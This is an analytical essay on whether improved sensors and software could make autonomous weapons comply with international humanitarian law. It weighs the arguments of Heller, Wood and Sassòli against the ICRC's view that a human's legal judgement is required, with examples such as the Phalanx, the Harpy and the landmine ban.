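# Could better sensors and software make autonomous weapons lawful under human command?

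## What autonomous weapons do and what the law asks before force is used

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person activates it. Its sensors take readings of the surroundings, a computer or simpler mechanism compares the readings with a stored pattern, and a match triggers the strike. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Since 2014 governments have discussed in Geneva whether the law should restrict these weapons further, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons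 regulation* (2026) reported.

Some lawyers and engineers expect that better sensors and software will let a weapon distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones well enough to satisfy the rules on force. Others reply that the rules bind people, and that a person has to judge the use of force, or at least command it, however well the machine performs.

### From activation to strike

The definition above is broad. It covers landmines and missile interceptors, and it does not require artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and find versions of it at the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. A British doctrine of 2017, since replaced, was stricter. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable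 of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the defence ministry to state that it owned no fully autonomous weapons. In 2022, Taddeo and Blanchard proposed another strict definition, under which an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could test such a machine well enough to field it lawfully, so this kind of definition makes autonomous weapons unlawful by definition.

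In a 2019 discussion paper, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation, described how an autonomous weapon applies force. Sensors produce data about the world, and a machine analyses it. If certain conditions hold, the machine applies force at a particular time and place, without anyone examining the data first. With artillery, by contrast, someone decides that a shell should land on a given spot at a given moment because the target is there. Moyes describes artillery as applying force to a "where and when", and an autonomous weapon as applying force to a "what". The commander of an autonomous weapon chooses the kind of thing to strike and the area and period in which the weapon will operate, and the sensor readings determine exactly when and where it applies force.

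A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that represents a target. It may be a weight on a pressure plate, the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle, the radar signature of an incoming missile or, for some torpedoes, an acoustic signature. A profile can also match things the weapon was not designed to hit. In Article 36's illustration, an anti-personnel mine explodes under a pressure of more than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150. The mines are meant for soldiers and military vehicles, but they respond only to weight, so a child or a farm tractor can also set them off.

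A designer can narrow the profile, but the weapon will then miss some real targets whose readings fall just outside it. A cruder profile catches more of the targets and more of everything else. Moyes takes the case of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. A commander who releases it against enemy armour where civilian traffic uses the same roads could cause great civilian harm, so the commander has to know what else fits the profile. Future profiles may well be richer, taking account of earlier readings or some features of the context. Even so, a profile written before the strike describes a type of object, not the particular object the weapon will encounter.

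### Two weapons already in service

The Phalanx is a gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy, it can by itself search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a threat, and then assess whether it has destroyed the threat. When the crew switches it to automatic operation, they do not know which missile will come, from what direction or exactly when. But they do know that the gun will stay on the ship and cover only the space close around it, and that few civilian objects fly at a warship the way a missile does.

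This is close to how autonomous weapons are usually used. According to the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, most operate where civilians are absent, many stay fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. The current Phalanx can also engage small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Civilians use boats and helicopters too, so the crew's own knowledge of what is nearby matters more than it did when the gun fired only at missiles and fast aircraft.

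The Harpy leaves its user with less information about the target. It is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, stays over an area until it detects a target, and then dives on it. *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), a sales brochure from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies, attacks and destroys enemy radars. Its seeker homes in on the radio energy a radar emits. IAI's product page adds that a user can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location.

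At launch, then, the crew may not know which of several radars will transmit, where it is, or whether it will transmit in ten minutes or much later. They also cannot be sure who will be beside the antenna, because a radar's signal identifies the transmitter but does not reveal the technicians, road or clinic next to it. The brochure is also the manufacturer's own claim and gives no figures on how well the seeker distinguishes one emitter from another.

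According to the ICRC, users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will occur. Legal questions about a particular target therefore become questions about every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active.

### Piloted drones and software that advises

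Many drones are not autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a human operator may make every decision about targets and force for a remotely operated drone, however far away the operator is. Some weapons can work either way. Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* describes a smaller relative of the Harpy that can lock on to a radar by itself or be guided by a person watching through its camera. Whether a strike by such a weapon was autonomous depends on how the operator used it, which public information often does not show.

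The ICRC's definition also excludes weapons that are autonomous only in other functions, such as a missile that steers itself or stays locked on a target a person has already picked. The same is true of decision-support software, which sifts intelligence and may propose targets, because an officer still decides whether to attack. This distinction is less clear in a busy headquarters. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias, and an officer who approves each suggestion within seconds may contribute very little to the decision.

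### The rules on attacks in armed conflict

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Its main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel, which developed the Phalanx and the Harpy, are not parties to it, but the ICRC considers the core rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to be customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. Article 49(1) defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a gun that shoots down missiles is subject to the same rules as a munition that seeks radars. Lawyers disagree on whether an autonomous weapon's attack begins at activation or only when the sensors find a match.

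*Distinction* (Articles 48, 51 and 52) limits attacks to combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature. A hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross can become a military objective and later cease to be one. Article 41 protects people who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. Articles 50(1) and 52(3) require attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person, or an object that normally serves civilian purposes, is civilian.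 Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective.

*Proportionality* (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker has to compare the two beforehand, and both vary with place and time. A mobile radar may stand in open desert one day and beside a market the next, and destroying it may matter little on a quiet night but a great deal during a raid on the air-defence network it belongs to. The ICRC accepts that an attacker may weigh loitering strikes on radars in the light of such a raid, provided that the raid is a concerted operation with definite limits. If a strike is not connected to such an operation, its own advantage has to outweigh the harm it causes.

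*Precautions in attack* (Article 57) are duties of those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and call off or suspend an attack once it emerges that the target is not lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The ICRC infers that if a commander could feasibly reduce civilian harm by using a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, Article 57 may require that weapon in place of an autonomous one.

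*Legal review* (Article 36 of the Protocol) takes place long before any battle. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers judge the weapon in its normal or expected use, so they must be able to predict how it will behave. The ICRC holds that a state must repeat the review if machine learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets.

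### Military necessity and strict necessity

On the usual reading, none of these rules requires an attacker to capture an enemy soldier, even when capture is possible. The principle of military necessity underlies these rules and allows only force that serves a legitimate military purpose and that no other rule forbids. A soldier may therefore shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep in barracks, because belonging to the opposing armed forces is enough to make the sleeper a target. The ICRC argued in 2009 guidance that even against a lawful target, force should not exceed what the situation requires, but several military lawyers rejected the argument.

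Human rights law and policing standards impose strict necessity, which means that force is lawful only when, and only as far as, no lesser means would do. A police officer who finds a murder suspect asleep therefore has to make an arrest. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC writes that officials may use force "only when absolutely necessary, as a measure of last resort", and concludes that autonomous weapons against people would probably be incompatible with this standard in law enforcement. The officer has to consider the particular person, the threat and the alternatives available at that moment, which requires much more than recognising an object such as a tank.

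Which standard applies depends more on what the force is for than on who uses it.

- **Combat.** The IHL rules on attacks govern fighting between the parties to an armed conflict.
- **Policing.** Strict necessity governs law enforcement in peacetime, and in wartime too when soldiers disperse a riot or stop a robbery.
- **Occupation.** An occupying army has to keep public order among the inhabitants and does so under the policing standard, but the rules on attacks return if organised fighting breaks out.
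- **Detention.** A captured fighter is hors de combat, so nobody may attack that person, and guards may use force only as strict necessity allows. Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention calls the use of weapons against prisoners of war "an extreme measure", even when they are escaping, and requires a warning first.

A checkpoint in an occupied town may go from policing to combat within a minute. An autonomous gun there would need one rule for using force before the change and a different one after it, and somebody would have to notice the change.

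Both standards have been part of the discussion from early on. Heyns, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, asked how far programming could make these weapons comply with IHL and with the human rights standards that protect life. Most of the later debate has concerned war. Amnesty International (2024) pointed this out to the UN Secretary-General and argued that policing with autonomous weapons raises "intractable challenges" under human rights law. The GGE's final report of September 2026 nevertheless covers IHL alone, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). A weapon could therefore satisfy every element of that text and still be unlawful for police to use.

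### Judgement, control and command

Diplomats often combine "judgement" and "control", though the words have different meanings. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that the September report superseded, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also called for a responsible chain of command as one way to secure this.

Suppose an officer sends a loitering munition to destroy air-defence radars in a valley. Human judgement is the officer's own assessment that the attack is lawful in the circumstances. The officer might conclude, for example, that only military radars are likely to transmit there and that the harm to nearby villagers would not be excessive. Human control is the power to direct or limit the weapon or its effects before or during the attack. The officer exercises it by setting the boundary of the search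 area, setting a self-destruct time, or calling off the attack over a radio link. Human command is authority together with responsibility. The general above the officer, who has never seen the valley, exercises it by setting the mission's aim and rules, leaving the execution to others, and answering for the result.

A person can have one of these without the others. An operator who has two seconds to press a stop button has some control but hardly any opportunity for judgement. A general commands thousands of soldiers without assessing each of their targets, and nobody thinks this is unlawful.

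Most of the measures in the GGE on LAWS draft are controls that people can exercise in advance: limits on the types of target, on the duration and area of the operation and on the number of engagements, and a rule that the weapon may not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The draft also required a human to assess the legal obligations, but did not specify when. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records that the GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether IHL always demands direct control or oversight while the weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can exercise judgement and control earlier. The final report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, as Human Rights Watch notes. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey then stated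 its understanding that these words do not demand constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. States have not yet agreed on what the wording requires people to do at the moment of the strike.

There are three positions on whether an autonomous weapon could be lawful. The first is that it could meet the law's requirements, including strict necessity, if its sensors and software identified lawful targets and the need for force at least as reliably as a careful human would. The second is that the law requires a human to judge that an attack is lawful, however accurate the machine becomes. The third is that human command is enough, so a commander may lawfully leave individual strikes to the machine if the commander understands the weapon, limits its targets, area and time in advance, and is accountable for the outcome.

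## The case that better sensors and software could satisfy the law

Lawyers who expect better technology to make autonomous weapons lawful begin with the rule of distinction. They argue that it doesn't specify whether a person or a sensor must identify the target. As Wood writes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), "IHL imposes obligations on belligerents, not their equipment." On this view, an attack is lawful if the weapon strikes only what its user may lawfully strike and the user has taken the precautions that Article 57 requires.

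Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, calls compliance with IHL "strictly relational" in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to critics. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks weapons may well pass this test in the air and at sea in the near future, but accepts that in close fighting in dense cities they may need decades to pass it, and may never do so.

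### From Arkin to Heller

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in the 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that engineers could build armed robots without the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. In Arkin's design, the robot would store the laws of war in its long-term memory as constraints on every mission, and changing them would require two-key permission.

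Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that autonomous weapons could not comply with the law. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, Schmitt (2013) objected that the report had confused weapons that the law prohibits as such with lawful weapons used unlawfully. A rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can murder a prisoner with it. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters may still be lawful to use against a submarine.

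Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, approaches the subject with more hope than scepticism, having seen people commit many violations in actual wars. Sassòli reasons that an engineer in a peaceful workplace is more likely to respect the law than a soldier under fire. But this hope comes with conditions, none of which better sensors alone would meet. According to Sassòli, states must clarify the accountability of those who produce and program the weapons, set parameters for comparing machines with people, and work out anew which precautions are feasible. Someone must also constantly update the machine on the military advantage at stake, because it cannot otherwise determine what is a military objective.

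Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), call scholars who insist that autonomous weapons will never comply with the law "techno-pessimists". Heller gives the fullest statement of the opposite view in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which combines the older legal arguments with several decades of research on how badly people decide under pressure.

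### What the rule of distinction forbids

Critics often ask whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians. Wood replies that the legal requirement of distinction applies to attacks, and that no bomb or artillery shell can distinguish anything. The people who use a weapon have to know its strengths and weaknesses and what is likely to be nearby, and decide when to use it on that basis. If an anti-tank weapon sometimes strikes heavy construction vehicles, for example, releasing it beside a busy building site may well be unlawful. Using it elsewhere in the same region could still be lawful if the enemy's armour is a critical target, no more discriminating weapon is available and the danger to the builders is not excessive. On this reading, a weapon's flaws limit its lawful uses but seldom rule them all out.

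Heller argues that where a weapon does have to recognise something, the law mostly relies on what an attacker can see. It uses paired categories, such as combatant and civilian or fighting and surrendering, and visible signs usually determine which one applies. A soldier in uniform who has no wish to fight is still a lawful target. So is a tank carrying wounded men, subject to proportionality. Heller calls this the "machine logic" of IHL and thinks it is deliberate, because frightened people can follow simple rules more easily than complicated ones.

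Surrender is the usual counterexample. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that its signals vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Heller and Wood both reply by citing the text of Article 41, which protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The ICRC's commentary on the article describes soldiers who lay down their arms and raise their hands or wave a white flag, aircrew who waggle their wings and ships that lower their flag. A machine can learn such signs, and Wood cites reports that South Korean sentry guns already recognise several of them. Heller points out that soldiers who fake surrender in order to attack have always been able to fool people too, since nobody would still risk it if it never worked.

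This answers part of Sparrow's objection, because no attacker has to read minds. But the commentary offers its signs as examples, introduced with the words "in general", and Article 41 also protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight in the circumstances. That wording may cover a terrified conscript who improvises a signal, but a list of known gestures would not include it.

Wounded soldiers pose a different difficulty, which Wood addresses with the Rendulic rule. Under this rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench must spare an enemy he can see is unconscious, but the law does not expect this of a pilot strafing the same trench, who cannot see the enemy's condition. The duty on the user of an autonomous weapon would likewise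 vary with the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting.

One could object that this gives commanders a reason to choose weapons that detect less. Wood accepts that Article 40 sets one limit. It forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, so a weapon used against people needs some minimal means of recognising the incapacitated, or a user who restricts it to single strikes. That still leaves a gap, because Article 57's duty to choose less harmful means refers to harm to civilians and does not mention wounded soldiers.

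Fighters without uniforms are even harder to identify. Wood proposes that the machine treat each person as a civilian until it detects that person using a weapon against soldiers or protected people. A machine following this rule would miss a lookout, or a man telephoning mortar coordinates, although both may be lawful targets. It would mostly err on the side of protecting civilians.

In an example from *Losing Humanity*, two children play with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Heller thinks a machine could often tell a toy from a rifle, and could translate the mother's words faster than a foreign soldier could. He concedes that a human would understand the scene better if the toys were convincing replicas and the mother shouted nothing as plain as "toy" or "play". But he then supposes that the soldier is a recruit who has not slept for 36 hours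 and has just lost a close friend, and that the children are fifteen, in which case the soldier may well shoot too.

Two replies to Heller appeared in the same journal. Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative*, objects that distinction requires more than recognising and classifying objects. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, argue that Heller's conception of IHL is too narrow and that his comparison of humans with machines is biased in favour of machines. Heller replies that none of the three identifies the judgement that machines would lack. Bo's own example is a pickup mistaken for a tank, and telling those apart is plainly a matter of recognition.

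Heller's argument is more convincing than his opponents' for tanks, warships and soldiers in uniform, but it is weaker for objects that become military objectives only through their use. A hotel looks much the same whether or not troops are sleeping in it, so better cameras would not help much if the relevant fact is who booked the rooms. The ICRC considers that such cases depend on contextual cues that generalised target profiles are poorly suited to capture.

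### A bomb or a drone

Wood tests the argument on an invented case. An enemy command centre in a city holds mostly military personnel, but also five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A few dozen more civilians work in the office building next door. Wood stipulates that the centre is important enough for proportionality to allow up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker has two weapons. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside and might hurt some people next door. A small armed drone recognises combat dress with high reliability and weapons with medium reliability. It would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because its software sometimes classifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol.

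Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be lawful too, since it kills fewer civilians. Article 57 would even oblige the attacker to use the drone. Better sensors could therefore make it compulsory to use an autonomous weapon that was previously only permitted.

One objection is that the bomb kills the secretary because she is near a military objective, whereas the drone aims at her. Wood answers that the drone is not an agent and does not aim at anything. It carries out a process that a person started, and in both cases that person directed the weapon at the same command centre, knowing that civilians would die.

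The disagreement depends on what counts as the attack. If the whole operation against the building is one attack, the drone's civilian victims are incidental, like the bomb's. If every shot is an attack, the drone fires at a particular woman whose status is in doubt, and the presumption in Article 50 protects her. A squad that stormed the building knowing it would shoot anyone who held a broom could hardly defend itself by pointing out that the building was a military objective. The ICRC's demand that users ensure the lawfulness of every possible strike also favours the second reading.

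Another weakness of Wood's case is that it supports using more discriminating machines more than it supports tolerating their known errors. Almost all the expected mistakes come from the software that looks for weapons. An operator who set the drone to fire only at combat dress would still hit most of the soldiers and would spare the cleaner with the mop. If that setting were feasible, the same duty that favours the drone over the bomb would also favour the narrower setting.

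### Weighing harm against advantage

The argument is weaker for proportionality, as its defenders admit. Software can already help estimate how many civilians a strike will harm, but it cannot easily estimate the strike's military value. Schmitt, otherwise a defender of these weapons, wrote in 2013 that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future. Heller agrees and adds that civilian harm and military advantage often have no common unit. For example, nobody has a formula for weighing damage to vital civilian infrastructure against one enemy tank with four soldiers in it.

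Heller argues that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is sometimes easy. Hardly any civilians are present in an attack on a submerged submarine, for example, and only massive civilian harm would be excessive when the target is exceptionally valuable. A more accurate weapon also causes less incidental harm. Human soldiers are not good at judging this harm either, because a cruise missile may fly for fifteen minutes after the decision to launch, while people walk into the target area.

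These replies work for the easy cases at both extremes. For cases in between, such as a target of moderate value with some civilians nearby, Heller argues only that people also do badly. That would matter if the law required only a good result, but critics argue that Article 57 also requires a person to make the assessment.

### The argument from restraint

Besides accuracy, supporters see an advantage in a machine's ability to wait before using force. People in war often kill to avoid being killed. Sassòli observed that a robot has no survival instinct and can therefore delay force "until the last, most appropriate moment", after confirming that the target and the attack are legitimate. Heller similarly expects that if a surrender were doubtful, an autonomous weapon would wait longer than a soldier and gather more information before firing.

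Both wrote about the rules on attacks. The argument becomes more ambitious when supporters extend it to strict necessity.

1. Strict necessity permits force only when, and only as far as, no lesser means would do.
2. People often break this rule because they fear for their own lives, so that they shoot too early or use more force than they need.
3. A machine has no life to defend. If it waits too long, its owner loses equipment.
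4. Designers can therefore make the machine wait, look again, give a warning and try lesser force first, even at the risk of losing it.
5. With good enough recognition, the machine could establish whether a threat to life is real and whether lesser means have failed.
6. A machine built in this way would use lethal force only when nothing less would do, and so would satisfy strict necessity.

The second premise has experimental support. In a study by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues that Heller cites, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who either held a gun or were surrendering. Anxious officers made almost twice as many mistakes as calm ones, and wrongly shot a surrendering suspect in nearly one in five cases. The fourth premise also has some support, because disabling someone with a shot to the arm or leg requires accuracy, and a machine may shoot more accurately than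 a tired person.

The third premise proves less than it seems to. Police officers also fire to protect other people, such as a hostage or a colleague. In those cases the machine's own safety is irrelevant, and waiting puts someone else at risk. A defender can reply that sending a machine instead of an officer puts one fewer person in danger, which removes a common reason for shooting. This is true, but it shows only that some killings would become unnecessary, and it leaves open what a machine should do when a hostage is in danger.

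Other critics doubt that anyone would build a weapon so slow to fire. Schwarz and Renic cite the systems theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, and insist on looking at existing targeting systems. They point to Project Maven, an American programme whose software finds and proposes targets, and whose operators approve as many as 80 an hour. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an earlier article on systematic killing, warns that replacing human labour with technical systems makes lethal force more dispassionate and leads to more violence. A weapon without feelings would not shoot too soon out of fear, as soldiers do, but it would not hesitate either.

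Heller answers that hesitation has a poor record of preventing killing. In 2023 the Early Warning Project, which monitors mass killing, listed 20 places where human beings were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. A state could also require its weapons to be designed to wait before using force. In war, however, it has little legal reason to do so, because IHL lets its forces shoot an enemy soldier on sight. The incentive to build such a machine is strongest in policing, where the fifth premise is also hardest to satisfy. Establishing that a man would not have put down a knife after another minute of talking is much harder than seeing that he holds one.

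### What human error proves

Heller's case depends at least as much on human error as on what machines might be able to do. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the captain came to believe that the aircraft was hostile. The ship's combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the operators believed it was descending. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, partly because its arches resembled those of a nearby Taliban base, though arches are common in the region. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a car of the make and model that the military expected a suicide bomber to use.

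In one Norwegian study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In a realistic simulation, naval air-defence officers favoured evidence that fitted their first guess, and experience made almost no difference. Misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq by one estimate that Heller cites, and 50% of those in Afghanistan by another. Heller doubts that training would help much, because researchers for the American and Canadian militaries have found no reliable way to remove such biases under combat conditions.

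All this is good evidence that people err, but none of these experiments compared soldiers with an autonomous weapon on the same task, so they don't show that a machine would have done better. The incidents in Afghanistan also pose a problem for Heller's argument. In both cases, people had formed a false belief about what a building or a car was. An autonomous weapon with a target profile based on that belief would have struck the same building or car, and perhaps others like it. Nor would a better camera correct a profile that is too broad, as in a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that Heller himself retells. In it, a commander hunts a white Jeep with a black roof and overlooks that most cars in the area fit the description.

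Heller partly answers this by favoring "meaningful human certification", proposed by the engineer Missy Cummings, over human control during the attack. Before the fighting starts, people select a lawful target or class of targets and confirm that the weapon can handle the mission. Certifiers have time to think and are not under fire, while an operator watching a fast weapon is likely either to trust it too much or to override it for no good reason. But planners far from the battlefield have often worked from bad information, so certification would reduce errors caused by panic and exhaustion more than those caused by bad intelligence.

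Bo also objects that nobody has clear benchmarks for how accurately people choose targets. Test results for a machine also describe its performance on a sample of data and may not hold in a new war. Heller replies that the same is true of soldiers, whom no exercise can expose to a realistic fear of death, and that a machine can train on many more situations. Neither side fully accounts for the fact that a fault in a program is present in every copy, whereas one soldier's bad judgement stays with that soldier. Engineers can correct all the copies at once, but only after they notice the fault.

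Even a supporter of autonomous weapons may distrust direct comparisons of human and machine reliability. Wood rejects them in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024), arguing that reliability at a task also depends on who is using the system and in what context. If so, a recognition score from a laboratory would show very little about the system's reliability in a particular attack.

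### Perfection, the average soldier or the best available means

Suppose the measurements existed. The parties would still have to agree on how good the machine must be.

IHL accepts that attackers make honest mistakes and requires only feasible precautions, so it cannot hold autonomous weapons to a standard of perfection. No rifle, bomb or soldier would pass a test that allowed no errors, and Wood is right that critics sometimes apply such a test to autonomous weapons alone.

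Heller usually compares the machine with actual human soldiers. This standard is low, and evidence of human error lowers it further. If frightened soldiers wrongly shoot one in five people who surrender, a machine that wrongly shoots one in six is an improvement, but no court would accept that rate as compliance with the law. The critics Heller quotes in support of the comparison use a stricter standard. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, for example, refer to "a competent and conscientious human soldier", who obeys the law even where the average soldier would not.

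The duty in Article 57 to choose less harmful means suggests also comparing an autonomous weapon with the best means available to the attacker for that particular attack. Wood and Heller both rely on this duty when they argue that a state may have to use an autonomous weapon that would spare civilians. The ICRC's reading of Article 57 implies that the duty can also count against autonomous weapons, because a machine may outperform a lone soldier and still do worse than a machine whose operator can stop the strike. Bo adds that most armed forces plan to combine people with machines, so the useful comparison is between different combinations.

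Heller accepts that teams of humans and machines need study and expects the results to vary. A human check helps when the machine's recommendations are inaccurate, but it may do harm if the person ignores accurate ones. The case for removing the person therefore depends on the machine performing better alone than under supervision, which is a much harder test than Heller's initial one of performing better than a soldier. The best-available-means standard is the only one of the three with a clear basis in the treaty's text. It does not replace the other rules, so an attack that causes less harm than any alternative is still unlawful if its target is a civilian.

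### Cluster munitions and landmines

States have twice had to decide by treaty whether better technology could cure an indiscriminate weapon, and they decided differently.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, a humanitarian treaty, bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions over an area. Article 2(2)(c) leaves some sensor-fused munitions outside the definition, partly because they have sensors that find their own targets. Such a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and designed to detect and engage a single target object. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it if that mechanism fails. The stated purpose of these requirements is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the dangers of unexploded submunitions.

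The precedent is narrow, because a munition must meet all five conditions to be exempt and the sensor is only one of them. According to the ICRC, legal commentators read the phrase "target object" to mean vehicles and other materiel, not people. The exemption also applies only to this treaty's ban. Anyone who fires an exempt munition must still comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and the ICRC maintains that technical features such as self-deactivation do not in themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions.

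States first tried technical and practical remedies for the harm mines cause. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the user lost control of them. A 1980 protocol on landmines, strengthened in 1996, introduced fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines could remain active. Most states judged this insufficient. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits every mine designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It makes no exception for better sensors, so even a mine that could tell a soldier from a child with perfect accuracy would be illegal for the treaty's parties.

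Supporters of better technology can fairly reply that no such mine existed in 1997, when states were dealing with crude devices that went on killing civilians long after wars had ended. The convention covers only mines and binds only the states that joined it. There would also have been less need for a special treaty if the general rules of IHL had already outlawed every weapon set off by a person's presence. The ban is therefore weak evidence that existing law forbids all autonomous weapons used against people, and better evidence of what states may choose to forbid. The ICRC cites both treaties in support of a new one that would ban autonomous weapons used against people and restrict those used against objects.

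The 1997 definition excludes one kind of anti-personnel explosive, the kind that a person detonates on command. Such a device falls outside the ban because a person sets it off, even if it is only a charge on a wire with no sensor.

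## The case that the law needs a human being's judgement

A soldier who manually detonates a mine must first decide that the law allows killing the person approaching. Some lawyers hold that the rules on attacks assume such a decision whatever the weapon, so better target recognition cannot replace it. The ICRC's position paper gives a full legal statement of this view, based on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and leaves aside ethics and accountability.

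The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out "certain technical tasks", such as detecting a signal and comparing it with a target profile. But it says people must decide whether the attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, and whether the machine's processes are good enough for that attack to comply with the law. Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes two civilian lorries in every hundred for troop carriers. Somebody would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable on an empty desert track or on a road full of refugees, because the tests cannot settle that.

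Two hypothetical machines help show how far this view depends on the limits of present technology. A perfect sensor would register every physical fact about a scene without error, including every gesture, pulse and hidden rifle. A perfect assessor would also have all the background information a careful lawyer could want, and would always draw the right legal conclusion from it. An argument that relies only on poor cameras would no longer hold if the perfect sensor existed, while one that relies on poor reasoning would hold until the perfect assessor existed.

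### The law binds people

Article 57 places its main duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so IHL can work only through what human beings decide and do. Human commanders and combatants therefore have to determine whether their attacks are lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. The ICRC also objects to describing a weapon as making a "decision", because in its view a human being always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

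Many governments use similar language. The GGE affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to ensuring lawful use, and in 2022 a group of 70 states stressed the need for humans to exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the GGE, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed a line in the draft text under which people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines.

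No advance in technology affects this argument. A weapon that never struck an unlawful target would still be equipment with no legal duties, just as tax software that never makes a mistake does not owe the tax.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that commanders may rely on software, as taxpayers do, because the human who activates the weapon has already made a judgement. An officer who sends a munition into a valley of radars, for example, has already concluded that attacking whatever transmits there is lawful. The American directive on autonomous weapons, which CNAS (2023), a Washington research organisation, quotes with comments, is consistent with this view. It requires the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, goes further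 and denies that the law of armed conflict requires human judgement. Wood says in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that IHL obliges belligerents and not their equipment. The ICRC starts from almost the same premise, so the premise alone cannot settle the dispute.

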